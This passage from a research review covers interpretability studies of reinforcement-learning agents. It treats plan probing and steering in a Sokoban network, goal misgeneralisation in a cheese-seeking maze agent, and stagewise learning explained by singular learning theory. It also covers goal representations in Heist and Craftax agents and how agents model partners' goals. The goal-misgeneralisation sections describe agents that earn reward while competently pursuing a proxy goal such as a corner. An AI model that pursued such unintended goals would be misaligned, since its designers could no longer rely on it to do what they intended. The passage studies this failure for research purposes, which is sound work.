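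Other decoded plans grow forwards from boxes, backwards from targets, or in several places at once, which led Bush and colleagues to compare the process to a parallel, two-way search. They also changed levels partway through an episode. When they added a wall that blocked the planned route, the agent formed a new plan in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it switched to the shortcut in three examples and missed it in two. They describe their evidence on how plans form as qualitative, and it comes largely from levels they designed by hand. They did not probe for a signal that a route will fail, so the claim that the agent evaluates its plans rests mainly on seeing it replace bad ones.

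### Steering the finished agent

Bush and colleagues used steering to test the third requirement, that plans influence actions. They built two sets of 200 levels (25 designs, each in eight orientations), with a short route and a long one in each level. In one set the routes are for the agent itself, and in the other they are for a box. Without steering, the agent chooses the short route.

To change that, they added the probe's "never" vector to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent, or the box, had set off along it. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random vectors.

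| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The result is clearest for the box's route in layer 3, where the trained probe succeeded about twenty times as often as the random vectors, and weakest for the same route in layer 1. The random vectors sometimes succeeded too, perhaps because disturbing the cell state along the short route can be enough to stop the agent from taking it.

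Part of the success may have another explanation. The agent can never step onto a wall, so wall squares always have the label "never", and the probe's vector for "never" may partly encode "wall". Adding it to the short route could then act like a barrier there instead of changing a plan directly. When Bush and colleagues added only the direction vectors, success fell much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. They suggest that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding squares it has marked as "never", but the same drop would also be expected if the "never" vector acted as a barrier.

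A further experiment avoids the problem because it uses no "never" vectors. It again uses corridors that the agent tends to seal, in 200 levels. The agent solves none of these levels without thinking steps and the vast majority with them. In one version, Bush and colleagues edited only the square at the corridor's entrance, adding the vector for the agent stepping there to enter. Although this edit contained no information about the box, at layer 2 it was highly successful at making the agent move the box aside and solve levels it would otherwise have failed. The network must have used the edited part of the plan to determine what to do with the box. Directly editing the box's route at layer 2 did no better than adding random vectors, but at layer 3 it was much more successful than editing the entrance.

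Together these results are strong evidence that the finished network acts on its plans. They provide less evidence about its goals, because Bush and colleagues edited the network's representations of routes, not outcomes. In Ward and colleagues' terms, showing that the agent intends to get the boxes onto the targets would require making the network represent the boxes as already there and then seeing it stop pushing.

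### The first 50 million transitions

After identifying the plans, Bush and colleagues refitted their probes at each checkpoint from the first 50 million transitions. Both concepts largely emerged early in this period. At 50 million transitions, the scores were still somewhat below those of the finished agent, which Bush and colleagues take to mean that the representations keep improving slightly for the rest of training. Some of that gap could come from the probes, which were trained on 3,000 episodes for the finished agent and 1,000 for the checkpoints. The probes have so few parameters that the effect of having fewer episodes is probably small.

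They then gave each checkpoint 1,000 levels of medium difficulty, harder than those it had trained on, and counted how many more it could solve with five thinking steps. The checkpoints that gained were those with high probe scores. Bush and colleagues report a strong correlation for the final layer and the same pattern in the other two. They think the agent begins to benefit reliably from extra computation only once its representations of the two concepts are well enough formed.

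For their last, more specific measurement, they decoded the plan at the first and fifteenth ticks of the thinking steps at each checkpoint and recorded how much it had improved. The ability to refine a plan also appeared early. The checkpoints that could improve their plans with the extra ticks were also the ones that solved more levels with them.

### What the shared timing supports

Bush and colleagues conclude from the shared timing that the agent uses these representations to plan. The timing could have counted against this conclusion. If early checkpoints had gained from thinking while the probes found no plans, the gain would have needed another explanation. If the probes had found accurate plans for tens of millions of transitions without any gain, the plans alone would clearly not have been enough to produce one. The link between refining a plan and solving more levels is better evidence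 than the timing, because it connects the gain to something that happens during the thinking steps.

Still, a correlation across checkpoints is easy to get, because almost everything about an agent improves early in training, and any two things that improve over the same period will correlate. In an invented example with 50 checkpoints, one every million transitions, a probe's score climbs in equal steps to its maximum at checkpoint 10. The gain from thinking starts at checkpoint 6 and climbs in the same way to its maximum at checkpoint 15. The gain lags behind the score by 5 million transitions throughout, yet their correlation across all 50 checkpoints is 0.90. A strong correlation can therefore occur even when one skill develops well before the other, or when the two are unrelated.

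General competence is the obvious common cause of both gains from extra thinking time and predictable future moves. A checkpoint that can barely play will fail most medium levels however long it thinks, so it has little chance to show a gain. It probably also wanders, which makes its future moves hard to predict from any input. Refitting the raw-board baseline at each checkpoint would help to separate the two explanations, but the published curves cover only the cell states.

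The counting method adds some noise. According to the paper's appendix, the count covers levels that a checkpoint failed by default but solved with thinking steps. It leaves out levels where thinking steps turned a success into a failure. Any disturbance to the network's memory at the start of an episode could cause some changes of both kinds, and the count would include only the improvements.

The labels also make it hard to say whether the representations or the gain came first. They record what the agent actually did, so a probe can only score well if the agent's behaviour matches whatever the activations encode. A checkpoint might already form sensible plans but have an output layer too poorly trained to follow them, and the probe would then score poorly despite the plans. In language models, He and colleagues found a delay of this kind. In Sokoban, a label that doesn't depend on the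 agent's behaviour, such as the route a good solver would choose, might reveal plans that the agent isn't yet following. Bush and colleagues didn't define an onset for either the representations or the gain, so their results don't give a lead time.

Steering early checkpoints would be the most direct test of causation, but Bush and colleagues report steering only fully trained agents. In the corridor levels, editing the agent's plan had much the same effect as giving it time to think, which is good evidence that plans cause the gain from thinking in the fully trained agent. It is reasonable to guess that they also caused the gain when it first appeared, some 200 million transitions earlier, but this hasn't been tested.

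The whole developmental record also comes from a single training run, so it can't show whether this timing is typical.

### Evidence from other networks

A separate study of a DRC agent gives some support for the timing of the behaviour. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that six thinking steps raised their agent's success rate by 4.7%. Most of the gain from thinking developed within the first 70 million training steps. The gain grew slightly until 200 million steps, then levelled off on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones.

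The decline is a reason to be cautious about using the gain to measure planning. An agent that gets better at medium levels will solve more of them straight away, leaving fewer that it can solve only by thinking first. Its plans could keep improving while the gain shrinks. If so, the correlation that Bush and colleagues found over the first 50 million transitions might weaken or even reverse later in training.

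Two more DRC agents provide similar evidence. The researchers trained each for 100 million transitions and examined them only at the end. One has a single layer and nine ticks per step. It solves 84.9% of unseen levels, and probes find both concepts in its cell state, but five thinking steps let it solve only 0.8% more of the medium levels. An agent can evidently have readable plans and still gain very little from thinking. The other agent has nine layers and one tick per step. It solves 94.2% of unseen levels and gains 5.3% from thinking.

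A third network represents plans but can't gain from extra thinking time. It is a ResNet, a standard design that passes its input through a stack of layers (here 24 blocks) and keeps no memory between steps. Standing still can't help it, because the same board always produces the same activations. Bush and colleagues nevertheless found both concepts in it, with the probes becoming more accurate over the earlier layers and less accurate later on. Steering was very successful at the first layer. The gain from thinking thus seems to require both plans and a memory in which to refine them, and whether a network has that memory depends on its architecture, not its training.

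These agents also show that what a probe can read may differ from what the network uses. In the nine-layer agent, probes for the box's route were slightly more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but steering the route worked much better at layer 6. Bush and colleagues suspect that the agent represents box routes in several layers but changes them in only one. In the ResNet, steering worked very well at the first layer, even though probes did better at later layers. The layer with the best probe score may therefore be the wrong place to steer an early checkpoint.

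The evidence outside Sokoban is weaker. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent on Mini PacMan, a maze game with food to eat and ghosts to avoid, and found little sign of the concept they had used to decode the Sokoban agent's own path. After some experimentation, they could decode with probes which squares the agent would visit within the next 16 steps. They call these results very preliminary, and a concept chosen after an earlier one has failed is more likely to fit by chance. They suspect that the agent plans towards a nearby object, such as a power pill, and that their 16-step concept only correlates with its real plan. If so, a probe designed for one game may miss plans in another because the plans have a different horizon.

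### AI agents repeat part of the analysis

In October 2026, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) used the Sokoban study as a test case for automated research. It used a system called Station, in which six language model agents propose projects, run experiments and publish papers for each other to read. Du and Chung gave the agents the game, a trained network and the question of whether the network forms internal plans, but no access to the web or the original paper. They had divided that paper's main findings into 11 items beforehand, and a language model checked the agents' final reports for each one.

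Over three runs, Station recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings, or 75.8%. It recovered nearly all the findings on probing, 63.9% of those on how plans form, and 60.5% of those on steering, but it missed the two-way search. Two other automated research systems, one of them tested with three different models, averaged between 6.1% and 19.2%. According to Du and Chung, these systems often committed early to probing for unsuitable concepts, which limited all their later work. This is consistent with Mini PacMan, where the choice of concept largely determined what the probes could find.

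This replication has limits. The original paper came out in April 2025, and the language models' knowledge cutoffs run from January 2025 to January 2026, so Du and Chung can't rule out that some of the models were trained on its findings. They point out that a finding counted only if the report backed it with experimental evidence, and that the other systems, which used models from the same families, recovered far less. The two papers also share an author, Stephen Chung. The marking seems sound, because an author of the Sokoban paper judged six reports without knowing which system had produced them and agreed with the automated marking on 64 of 66 items.

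The agents worked from one trained checkpoint, and none of the 11 items concerns how the plans developed. Their results make it more likely that another team would find the same plans in the finished network, but they give no evidence about when those plans appeared. The developmental experiment would be harder to repeat, since it requires training new Sokoban agents and saving checkpoints along the way. Station also did worst, at 41.9%, on the one task in the study that required the agents to train their own networks.

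## How an agent's goals change in stages during training

The Sokoban experiments are about an agent's routes rather than its goals. An agent's goal can also change during training, and it may earn high reward while pursuing a goal its designers never intended.

### The cheese in the corner

Designers might reward a mouse in a walled grid for reaching a piece of cheese, but put the cheese in the top left corner in most training levels. In those levels, a mouse that seeks the corner does as well as one that seeks the cheese. When the cheese is somewhere else, the corner-seeking mouse still walks competently to the corner and misses the cheese. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. The CoinRun agent that kept running to the far right is another example. Two groups, led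 by Lauro Langosco and Rohin Shah, introduced the term in 2022.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call the cheese the true goal and the corner a proxy goal. Training discourages corner-seeking only in levels where the cheese is not in the corner. Suppose that 1 level in 100 is like this and that returns lie between 0 and 1. A perfect corner-seeker's average return is then at most 0.01 below the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a training method which accepts any policy within such a margin may end up with the corner-seeker. The theorem shows that misgeneralisation is possible but not that it is likely, because it doesn't cover which of the acceptable policies training tends to find.

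One remedy for goal misgeneralisation uses regret, the gap between the return an agent gets and the best return it could have got. An adversary picks the training levels where the agent's regret is highest. If a mouse heads for the corner and ignores the cheese, its regret is highest in levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so it keeps meeting those levels until it learns to go to the cheese. In experiments, methods built on this idea led to less misgeneralisation than training on a fixed mix of levels, but did not always prevent it.

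### Three stages on one grid

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) used a simpler version of this grid to follow the agent's behaviour through training. Their grid is 13 by 13 squares with walls around the edge, which leaves 11 by 11 open squares. The mouse earns 1 point for reaching the cheese, multiplied by a discount factor γ for every move after the first. With γ at 0.98, reaching the cheese on the tenth move earns 0.83 points.

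The cheese lies on a random square with probability α, the mixing parameter, and in the top left corner otherwise. If α is 0, the agent only sees cheese in the corner and learns to go there wherever the cheese is. If α is 1, the cheese is no more likely to be in the corner than on any other square, and the agent never develops a preference for the corner. For values in between, the agent passes through stages during training.

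In stage 1, the mouse moves up or left with equal probability whatever it observes, so it drifts into the corner and wastes moves pushing against walls on the way. In stage 2, it heads straight for the corner, passing through the cheese if that takes no extra moves. In stage 3, it heads for the cheese wherever it is. The agent stays in each of the first two stages for a long time and switches between stages quickly.

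In stage 2, the mouse seeks the corner but also reaches the cheese whenever the cheese is neither below nor to the right of the mouse's starting square. Counting the possible boards shows that this is the case for 29% of those with randomly placed cheese. To reach the cheese on these boards, the mouse has to stop moving left once it is directly below the cheese. So the position of the cheese already affects the mouse's moves before it starts to seek the cheese everywhere.

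Elliott and colleagues identified the stages from behaviour alone. The grid allows only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so they could calculate the agent's exact regret and its move probabilities in each one. They assigned a checkpoint to a stage if the distance between its policy and the nearest policy of that type was at most 15% of the largest possible distance. Tightening this threshold to 8.5% lengthened the measured gap between stages 1 and 2 by 43%.

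The experiment covered 12 combinations of α and γ, with 14 or 15 agents trained at each. All the agents reached stage 1 early, but their later development depended on the settings. When γ was 0.99 and α was 0.6 or 0.7, the agents skipped stage 2 and went directly from moving up or left at random to seeking the cheese. Goal misgeneralisation was therefore not a necessary step towards the intended goal.

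Where stage 2 did appear, a simple formula predicted the number of training updates before it began to within about 9%:

$$-180.2 + 687.9\,\alpha + \frac{15.1}{1-\gamma}$$

With α at 0.6, the formula gives about 740 updates for a γ of 0.97 and 990 for a γ of 0.98. This makes sense because a lower γ reduces the reward more for each wasted move, which gives the agent more reason to stop bumping into walls. The effect of α is more surprising. Elliott and colleagues reason that moving the cheese more often increases the incentive to leave stage 1, yet in their formula each increase of 0.1 in α delays stage 2 by about 69 updates.

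### Why a worse policy can win for a while

Elliott and colleagues explain the long stays in poor policies with singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. It deals with models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one setting of the weights. It spreads probability over all of them and shifts that probability as data comes in. The theory describes where most of the probability lies after $n$ episodes, using a quantity called the free energy. For a region of weights around one solution, leaving out smaller terms, it is

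$$F = nG + \lambda \log n$$

where $G$ is the regret of that solution and $\lambda$ is its local learning coefficient, or LLC. The probability of a region is proportional to $e^{-F}$, so the learner favours the region with the lowest free energy.

The LLC, $\lambda$, measures how precisely the weights have to be set. Near a solution, some weight settings raise the regret by less than a small amount $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^\lambda$. For example, if a network has two weights and its extra regret is $w_1^2$, then $w_1$ has to stay within $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of zero, $w_2$ makes no difference, and $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the extra regret is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, both weights have to stay close to zero, and $\lambda$ is 1. A solution with a low LLC is simple in the sense that many settings of the weights achieve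 it.

Both regret and complexity add to the free energy, but the cost of regret grows in proportion to $n$, while the cost of complexity grows only with its logarithm. With few episodes, a simple policy with some regret can therefore beat a complex policy with none. As the episodes accumulate, the complex policy wins. If the two policies differ by $\delta\lambda$ in complexity and by $\delta G$ in regret, the switch comes at the number of episodes $n^*$ for which

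$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}$$

In an invented example, going to the corner has an LLC of 20 and a regret of 0.05, while going to the cheese has an LLC of 30 and zero regret. Then $\delta\lambda$ is 10, $\delta G$ is 0.05, and their ratio is 200. With natural logarithms, $n^*$ is about 1,460.

| Episodes seen | 500 | 1,400 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy of going to the corner | 149.3 | 214.9 | 221.3 | 420.3 |
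| Free energy of going to the cheese | 186.4 | 217.3 | 219.4 | 255.5 |

The switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. At 1,400 episodes, going to the corner is about 11 times as probable as going to the cheese, but at 1,500, going to the cheese is about 6 times as probable.

The formula also suggests why rare counterexamples are a problem. If levels with the cheese away from the corner become ten times rarer, the regret of going to the corner falls to 0.005, and the switch is delayed until about 19,800 episodes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that training might permit the wrong goal under these conditions. The free energy formula gives a reason a Bayesian learner would prefer that goal, provided it is simpler.

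### What happened to the LLC

If gradient training behaves similarly, the LLC should rise whenever the regret suddenly drops. To test this, Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC at checkpoints from 25 training runs with α at 0.6 and γ at 0.98. At this setting, the cheese is in the corner in about 40% of levels. They chose this setting because it produced the largest share of runs with both transitions.

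To estimate a checkpoint's LLC, the researchers repeatedly added random noise to its weights while pulling them back towards the checkpoint and towards lower regret. They averaged the rise in regret and multiplied it by 1,000, so an LLC of 28.4 means that the altered copies' regret was on average 0.028 higher than the checkpoint's. Each estimate took about five hours on a graphics card, compared with about three hours to train an agent from start to finish.

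| Stage | What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, through the cheese if convenient | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | Heads for the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The LLC rose rapidly at each transition, just as the regret fell. Elliott and colleagues call the pair of curves "opposing staircases".

The rise might partly reflect how Elliott and colleagues measured it. Average return on this grid can't exceed 1, so if an agent already performs badly, its return can fall less when its weights are disturbed, which keeps its estimated LLC low. They tested whether the LLC was a linear function of regret in the 23 runs that showed all three stages, and found that it was not (p ≈ 0.0001). But a curved relationship would also fail this test, so the result doesn't fully answer the objection.

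Two other results are more convincing. During stage 3, the LLC gradually fell in every run although the policy and the regret hardly changed, so regret can't account for the fall. Elliott and colleagues think that training was simplifying how the agent implemented the policy.

They also repeated the measurement using only levels with the cheese in the corner, where the stage 2 and stage 3 policies are both perfect, with zero regret. The transition between them still often appeared as a spike in the LLC or a sudden change in its slope. This is evidence that the network's solution had changed even though its behaviour on these levels had not. These estimates varied much more within and between runs, so they are less reliable than the main result. The overall size of the weights grew steadily throughout training, with neither the steps nor the decline.

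### What the theory leaves open

Researchers can't infer what the network represents from a higher LLC. They learned that the mouse had begun to seek the cheese by looking at its moves, and couldn't have learned it from the LLC's rise from 126 to 329 alone. They calculate the LLC from the weights and the regret those weights produce, so they can't use it to determine whether any pattern in the activations stands for "cheese" or "corner".

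The LLC also can't distinguish between two accounts of how the goal changed, because it might rise under either. Elliott and colleagues contrast the common view that later policies refine and add to earlier ones with their own view that a transition can replace the underlying algorithm. On this grid, the stage 2 policy is already optimal whenever the cheese lies on the way to the corner. In stage 3, training could have kept that policy and added the missing cases, or replaced it with a new one.

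The larger gap is between the theory and the training. The proof concerns a Bayesian learner that weighs every setting of the weights, whereas the real agent has one setting at a time and changes it in small steps towards higher reward. Elliott and colleagues say that nobody has worked out how the two are related, and they use the theory only for qualitative predictions.

The paper's figures show why this restraint is needed. On its grid, the policy of stage 2 has about 0.37 more regret than that of stage 3 (calculated here from the rules of the game), and the measured difference in LLC is about 202. With these values, the formula predicts the switch at roughly 4,600 episodes. But each training update used 9,600 episodes, and in the run shown in detail, the mouse was still heading for the corner after 2,000 updates, or about 19 million episodes. The theory correctly predicts the direction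 of the changes, but its estimate of when an agent will give up the wrong goal is too low by a factor of thousands, at least if every training episode counts as one observation.

The proof requires that no episode earn more than the best policy earns on average from the same starting position. This holds on the cheese grid, where the result of every move is certain, but not on the grid with the slippery floor, where the best policy averages 5.1 points and a lucky run earns 7. So the theorem doesn't yet cover situations with risk, in the sense of a small chance of a very bad outcome. In the November 2026 revision, Elliott and colleagues thank Edmund Lau for finding an error in their original statement of this condition. The theory treats the policies in stages 1 and 2 as only locally the best, and for such policies the formula requires a further condition that researchers have to verify case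 by case.

### Looking for the goal in the activations

Researchers have to examine a network's activations to find out whether it represents its goal. They did this for two other agents, and the results support different conclusions.

One agent plays Heist, a maze game in which it has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening a lock with each, before it can reach a gem. The network is small, with five convolutional layers (layers that scan the image for local patterns). Its developers trained it for about 800 million steps and saved 60 checkpoints at equal intervals. They found that the same channels (maps of activations that a layer computes) respond to every key and to the gem, but at different strengths. Activations are strongly negative at the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero once it has collected what was there.

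A linear probe on the third layer identified the current target with 99.3% accuracy. This is weak evidence on its own, because the next target can be inferred from the keys left on the board. The interventions are better evidence. In a maze with no locks, the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time without intervention. When the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in the fourth layer, it went for the green key first 94% of the time and still found its way. They also set the activations to zero in all but one arm of a cross-shaped maze, and the agent always went to the remaining arm.

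These edits show that activations control where the agent goes next. They are weaker evidence about its goal, because the second edit made the agent avoid the edited arms no matter which object was in them. Adding a constant to a whole layer may also work through a different mechanism from the one the network uses when it switches targets itself.

Most of the results come from one of the 60 available checkpoints. Across the others, the general pattern of negative activations persisted but the roles of individual channels drifted, so a probe or edit made for one checkpoint might fail at another. It is not known when the pattern first appeared, or whether it came before the agent could collect keys in the right order.

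The other agent, a transformer with about 5 million weights, was trained for a billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game with resources to gather, tools to make and monsters to fight. Linear probes on its activations could predict which goals it seemed to be pursuing, but probes on the raw observation did just as well. Steering along the directions found by the activation probes didn't make the agent pursue anything else.

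This agent may still have goals. Its surroundings and inventory often make it obvious what it should do next, so the probe on the raw observation already scores highly, and a probe on the activations has little room to improve on it. A fairer test would need situations that look the same but in which agents with different goals would act differently. The failed steering is more informative, but it rules out only the directions the researchers tried.

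The researchers had more success with an experiment on the weights. They trained copies of the Craftax agent on narrower rewards, such as one for killing cows, and then transplanted some of the changed weights into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, made the original do as well on the new task as the retrained copy. They interpret this as the agent having a set of goal-specific reflexes, because they found no single mechanism that could be set to any goal. If they are right, training could change an agent's goal by strengthening a few existing reflexes, without creating a new representation that a probe could detect.

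### Goals left over from earlier training

On the cheese grid, the reward stayed the same and the agent's behaviour eventually came to match it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies what happens when the reward changes partway through training. It examines only behaviour, not activations.

Brown and Young trained agents to navigate 8-by-8 mazes and reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one goal for 3 million steps. Others did the same and then trained on a second goal for another 3 million steps. This gave 108 agents, or 298 including those that also saw a distracting object during training. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 possible pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

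The agents' choices between such pairs were fairly consistent, even though training had never required them to make such choices. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. Excluding near-ties, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90% of held-out pairs.

Agents kept old goals after training on a new task. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds, though the second task had rewarded neither. Old goals could also block new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross favoured crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone, because it had already learned to go for red objects and this goal also led it to the red cross.

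Brown and Young reproduce these effects with a small model of how preferences change. Each feature has a value, and the value of an object is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until the goal reaches a target value $c$. In a simplified version that treats all features alike, the update is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{c - \phi \cdot w_{\text{old}}}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi$$

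where $w$ is the list of feature values and $\phi$ has a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for every other feature. With a target of 2 and all values starting at 0, the model gives these results:

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
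| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the third row, the red cross already has a value of 1 when the second task begins, so training only has to add another 1. Training splits this equally between red and cross, so cross ends up with half the value it would otherwise have had. The last two rows differ only in the order of the tasks. The agents showed the same dependence on order when their two goals shared a feature, but no strong sign of it when the goals shared none.

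The full model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and black, the colour of the maze walls, mattered least. On a measure of error where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.368, the full model scored 0.151. A version without information about the first task scored 0.204, so an agent's earlier training matters. But a version with information about both tasks and not their order scored 0.153, almost as good as the full model. The order of the tasks matters in particular cases, but it explains little of the overall variation.

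The blocking effect resembles the long stays on the cheese grid. In both cases the agent already earns much of the reward by pursuing something other than the intended goal, so it has little pressure to learn the rest. But the mouse in stage 2 still missed the cheese on many boards, and further training corrected it. An agent that seeks red things already reaches every red cross in its training mazes, so more training of the same kind gives it no incentive to learn to seek crosses.

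Brown and Young used one type of network and one training algorithm. They trained an agent on each sequence of tasks only once, so their averages over many sequences are more reliable than any single case. The feature values are part of their model of the agents' behaviour. Probes and steering could test whether the networks, which have 4.8 million weights each, contain anything that corresponds to these values.

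## What agents represent about other agents' goals

An agent that shares its environment with others often has to anticipate what they will do, so its activations may carry information about another agent's goal as well as its own plan. Researchers have found such information in trained agents, but they can't easily tell when it appeared during training, because the other agents are usually learning too. If those agents become easier to predict, a probe's accuracy can rise even though the probed agent has learned nothing new about them.

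### Three agents and three landmarks

In the landmark game that Matiisen and colleagues used, three agents do best if each covers a different landmark without colliding, but nobody assigns the landmarks and the agents can't communicate. Each agent observes its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents. It has no memory and doesn't observe the others' velocities, so it has to judge where they are going from a single observation.

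After training the networks for 100,000 episodes, the researchers froze them and ran 4,000 more episodes of 25 steps each. For each step, they fitted a separate linear probe to predict which landmark another agent would be covering at the end of the episode. Probes on the first of the network's two hidden layers were right 50–70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Probes on the second layer and on the raw observation did worse. In the extended 2023 journal version, Matiisen and colleagues report 55–80% accuracy from the first layer and close to chance from the raw observation. They suggest that the second layer has more to do with choosing an action and has lost some of the information.

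The probe beat chance even at the first step, possibly because each agent tends to go to the nearest landmark. The activations at that point may encode little more than which agents are close to which landmarks. Accuracy rose during the episode but never reached 100%. Matiisen and colleagues think this is because an agent only needs to know whether its own landmark will be free, not which of the other agents will take which of the remaining two landmarks.

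The 33% baseline may be too low. When three agents end up on three different landmarks, each agent's own destination rules out one option for the other two, so a probe that read only the agent's own plan could be right half the time. Matiisen and colleagues could generally decode an agent's own destination better than the others', so this shortcut might explain the lower end of their accuracy range, but the upper end is too high for it to explain. A simple control would be to score the probe separately for each landmark the agent itself ends up on.

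### Favourite landmarks

Matiisen and colleagues found and removed another shortcut. When they first trained the agents together in the ordinary way, each agent developed a favourite landmark. For the run they describe in detail, they counted only the episodes where each landmark had exactly one agent on it. In those episodes, one agent went to its favourite 99% of the time, and the other two went to theirs 74% and 75% of the time. Always guessing the first agent's favourite was therefore right 99% of the time for that agent, without using the activations.

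This is co-adaptation, in which agents that train together adjust to each other's habits. During training, these three had largely settled who goes where, so they had little need to work it out during an episode. To prevent this, the researchers trained new agents and shuffled their order at the start of every episode, so an agent could no longer assume that the first agent in its observation would go to landmark 3. All the probe accuracies above come from agents trained with shuffling. Some preferences remained, which may be why the probe on the observation still did slightly better than chance.

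### Partners that always go to one landmark

The researchers also tested whether agents could adapt to unfamiliar partners. They paired one trained agent with two scripted ones that each went straight to a fixed landmark, leaving one landmark free. In the detailed run, the agent with the 99% preference for one landmark completed the task in 78% of episodes when that landmark was free, but in 5% and 2% when the free landmark was one of the other two.

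The table gives the share of episodes in which the agents covered all three landmarks, averaged over five training runs. With an ensemble, several networks take turns controlling each agent. With shared weights, all three agents use the same network.

| Training method | With partners from training | With fixed-landmark partners | Standard deviation with fixed-landmark partners |
|---|---|---|---|
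| Ordinary | 55.2% | 31.0% | 29.9 |
| Ensemble | 60.8% | 29.5% | 32.4 |
| Shared weights | 32.8% | 38.0% | 5.3 |
| Shuffled order | 43.0% | 40.4% | 5.5 |

An agent that ignored its partners could succeed at most about 33% of the time, because each of the three landmarks is free equally often. Agents trained the ordinary way or with ensembles stay below this limit. Shuffled agents exceed it, so they must respond to their partners to some extent, but they may only be reacting to where their partners are rather than anticipating where they will go. Matiisen and colleagues did not edit the activations, so it remains unknown whether the agents use the information the probe decoded.

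All these results come from fully trained agents. The journal version adds cross-validation and significance tests but no earlier checkpoints, so neither version can show when during training the representation appeared.

### Attempts in Sokoban and Overcooked

In the blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent? (Part 1)*, Calvin Cao (2026) tried to extend Bush and colleagues' Sokoban methods to pairs of agents. Cao started with a nine-by-seven grid where two agents have to reach goals at the ends of three corridors. Neither agent observes the other's goal, and they lose points for colliding. The network was a modified version of the DRC from the Sokoban study. A probe for the partner's corridor had a macro F1 of 0.344 (about chance) at the start of the episode and 0.903 by step five.

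By step five, however, the partner may already be in its corridor or right in front of it. Cao reports no probe on the raw board, so the score may reflect what the agent can see rather than what it has inferred. Adding the probe's vectors to the activations to steer the agent slightly changed its next-action probabilities but not its route, and only the vector for the right-hand corridor had more effect than a random one. Cao's explanation is that the direction that best predicts the partner's goal differs from the one the policy uses. The agent may also not have used the information at all.

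The experiment with two-agent Sokoban failed earlier, during training. The levels were designed for one player, so one agent solved the puzzle while the other stood in a corner to avoid penalties for moving. Cao then turned to Overcooked, a game in which players cook and serve soup together, and used agents that others had trained. Their networks compress the kitchen into 64 numbers, with no separate activations for each square. Adding a vector for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points, but Cao couldn't tell which dish the edit concerned or which agent was supposed to be holding it.

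Cao also identified a flaw in the original corridor experiment. Both agents used the same weights, so an agent's activations might predict its partner's moves because the two networks were identical, not because the agent had learned to infer goals from what it observed. Cao plans to train future agents with separate weights.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) had more success with Overcooked in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, although they studied a partner's abilities rather than its goals. They trained an agent with memory alongside partners that differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. The agent could tell its partner which of the two jobs to do. The partners' networks were frozen, so the partners couldn't adapt to the agent.

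At the start of an episode, probes could not decode the partner's speeds from the agent's memory, but they became more accurate as the agent watched its partner work. The probes were much less accurate on a version of the agent that couldn't assign jobs, which suggests that agents represent more about their partners when the information is useful. But accuracy also rose during the episode for an agent that had trained with only one partner and never needed to tell partners apart, so some of the decodable information may be a by-product of remembering recent events. In a separate test, the researchers swapped the partner halfway through an episode for one with the opposite strengths. The agent gave the new partner a different job, and soup production recovered. This behavioural evidence of adaptation again comes only from agents that had finished training.

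### Studies that follow agents through training

Two studies, both later published in peer-reviewed journals, examined agents at several points in training, though neither probed specifically for another agent's goal. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents for 450,000 games of Capture the Flag, in which two teams try to steal each other's flags. They fitted probes for 200 yes-or-no facts about the game. Agents learned about the bases and the flags before they learned about their teammate's situation. After 45,000 games, many neurons together encoded whether the teammate was holding the flag, and by about 200,000 games a single neuron did.

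Whether a teammate holds the flag is a fact about the present, but it is a good predictor of where the teammate will go next. Following a teammate became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. A rule for detecting when a behaviour first appears would have missed it if applied only to the final checkpoints.

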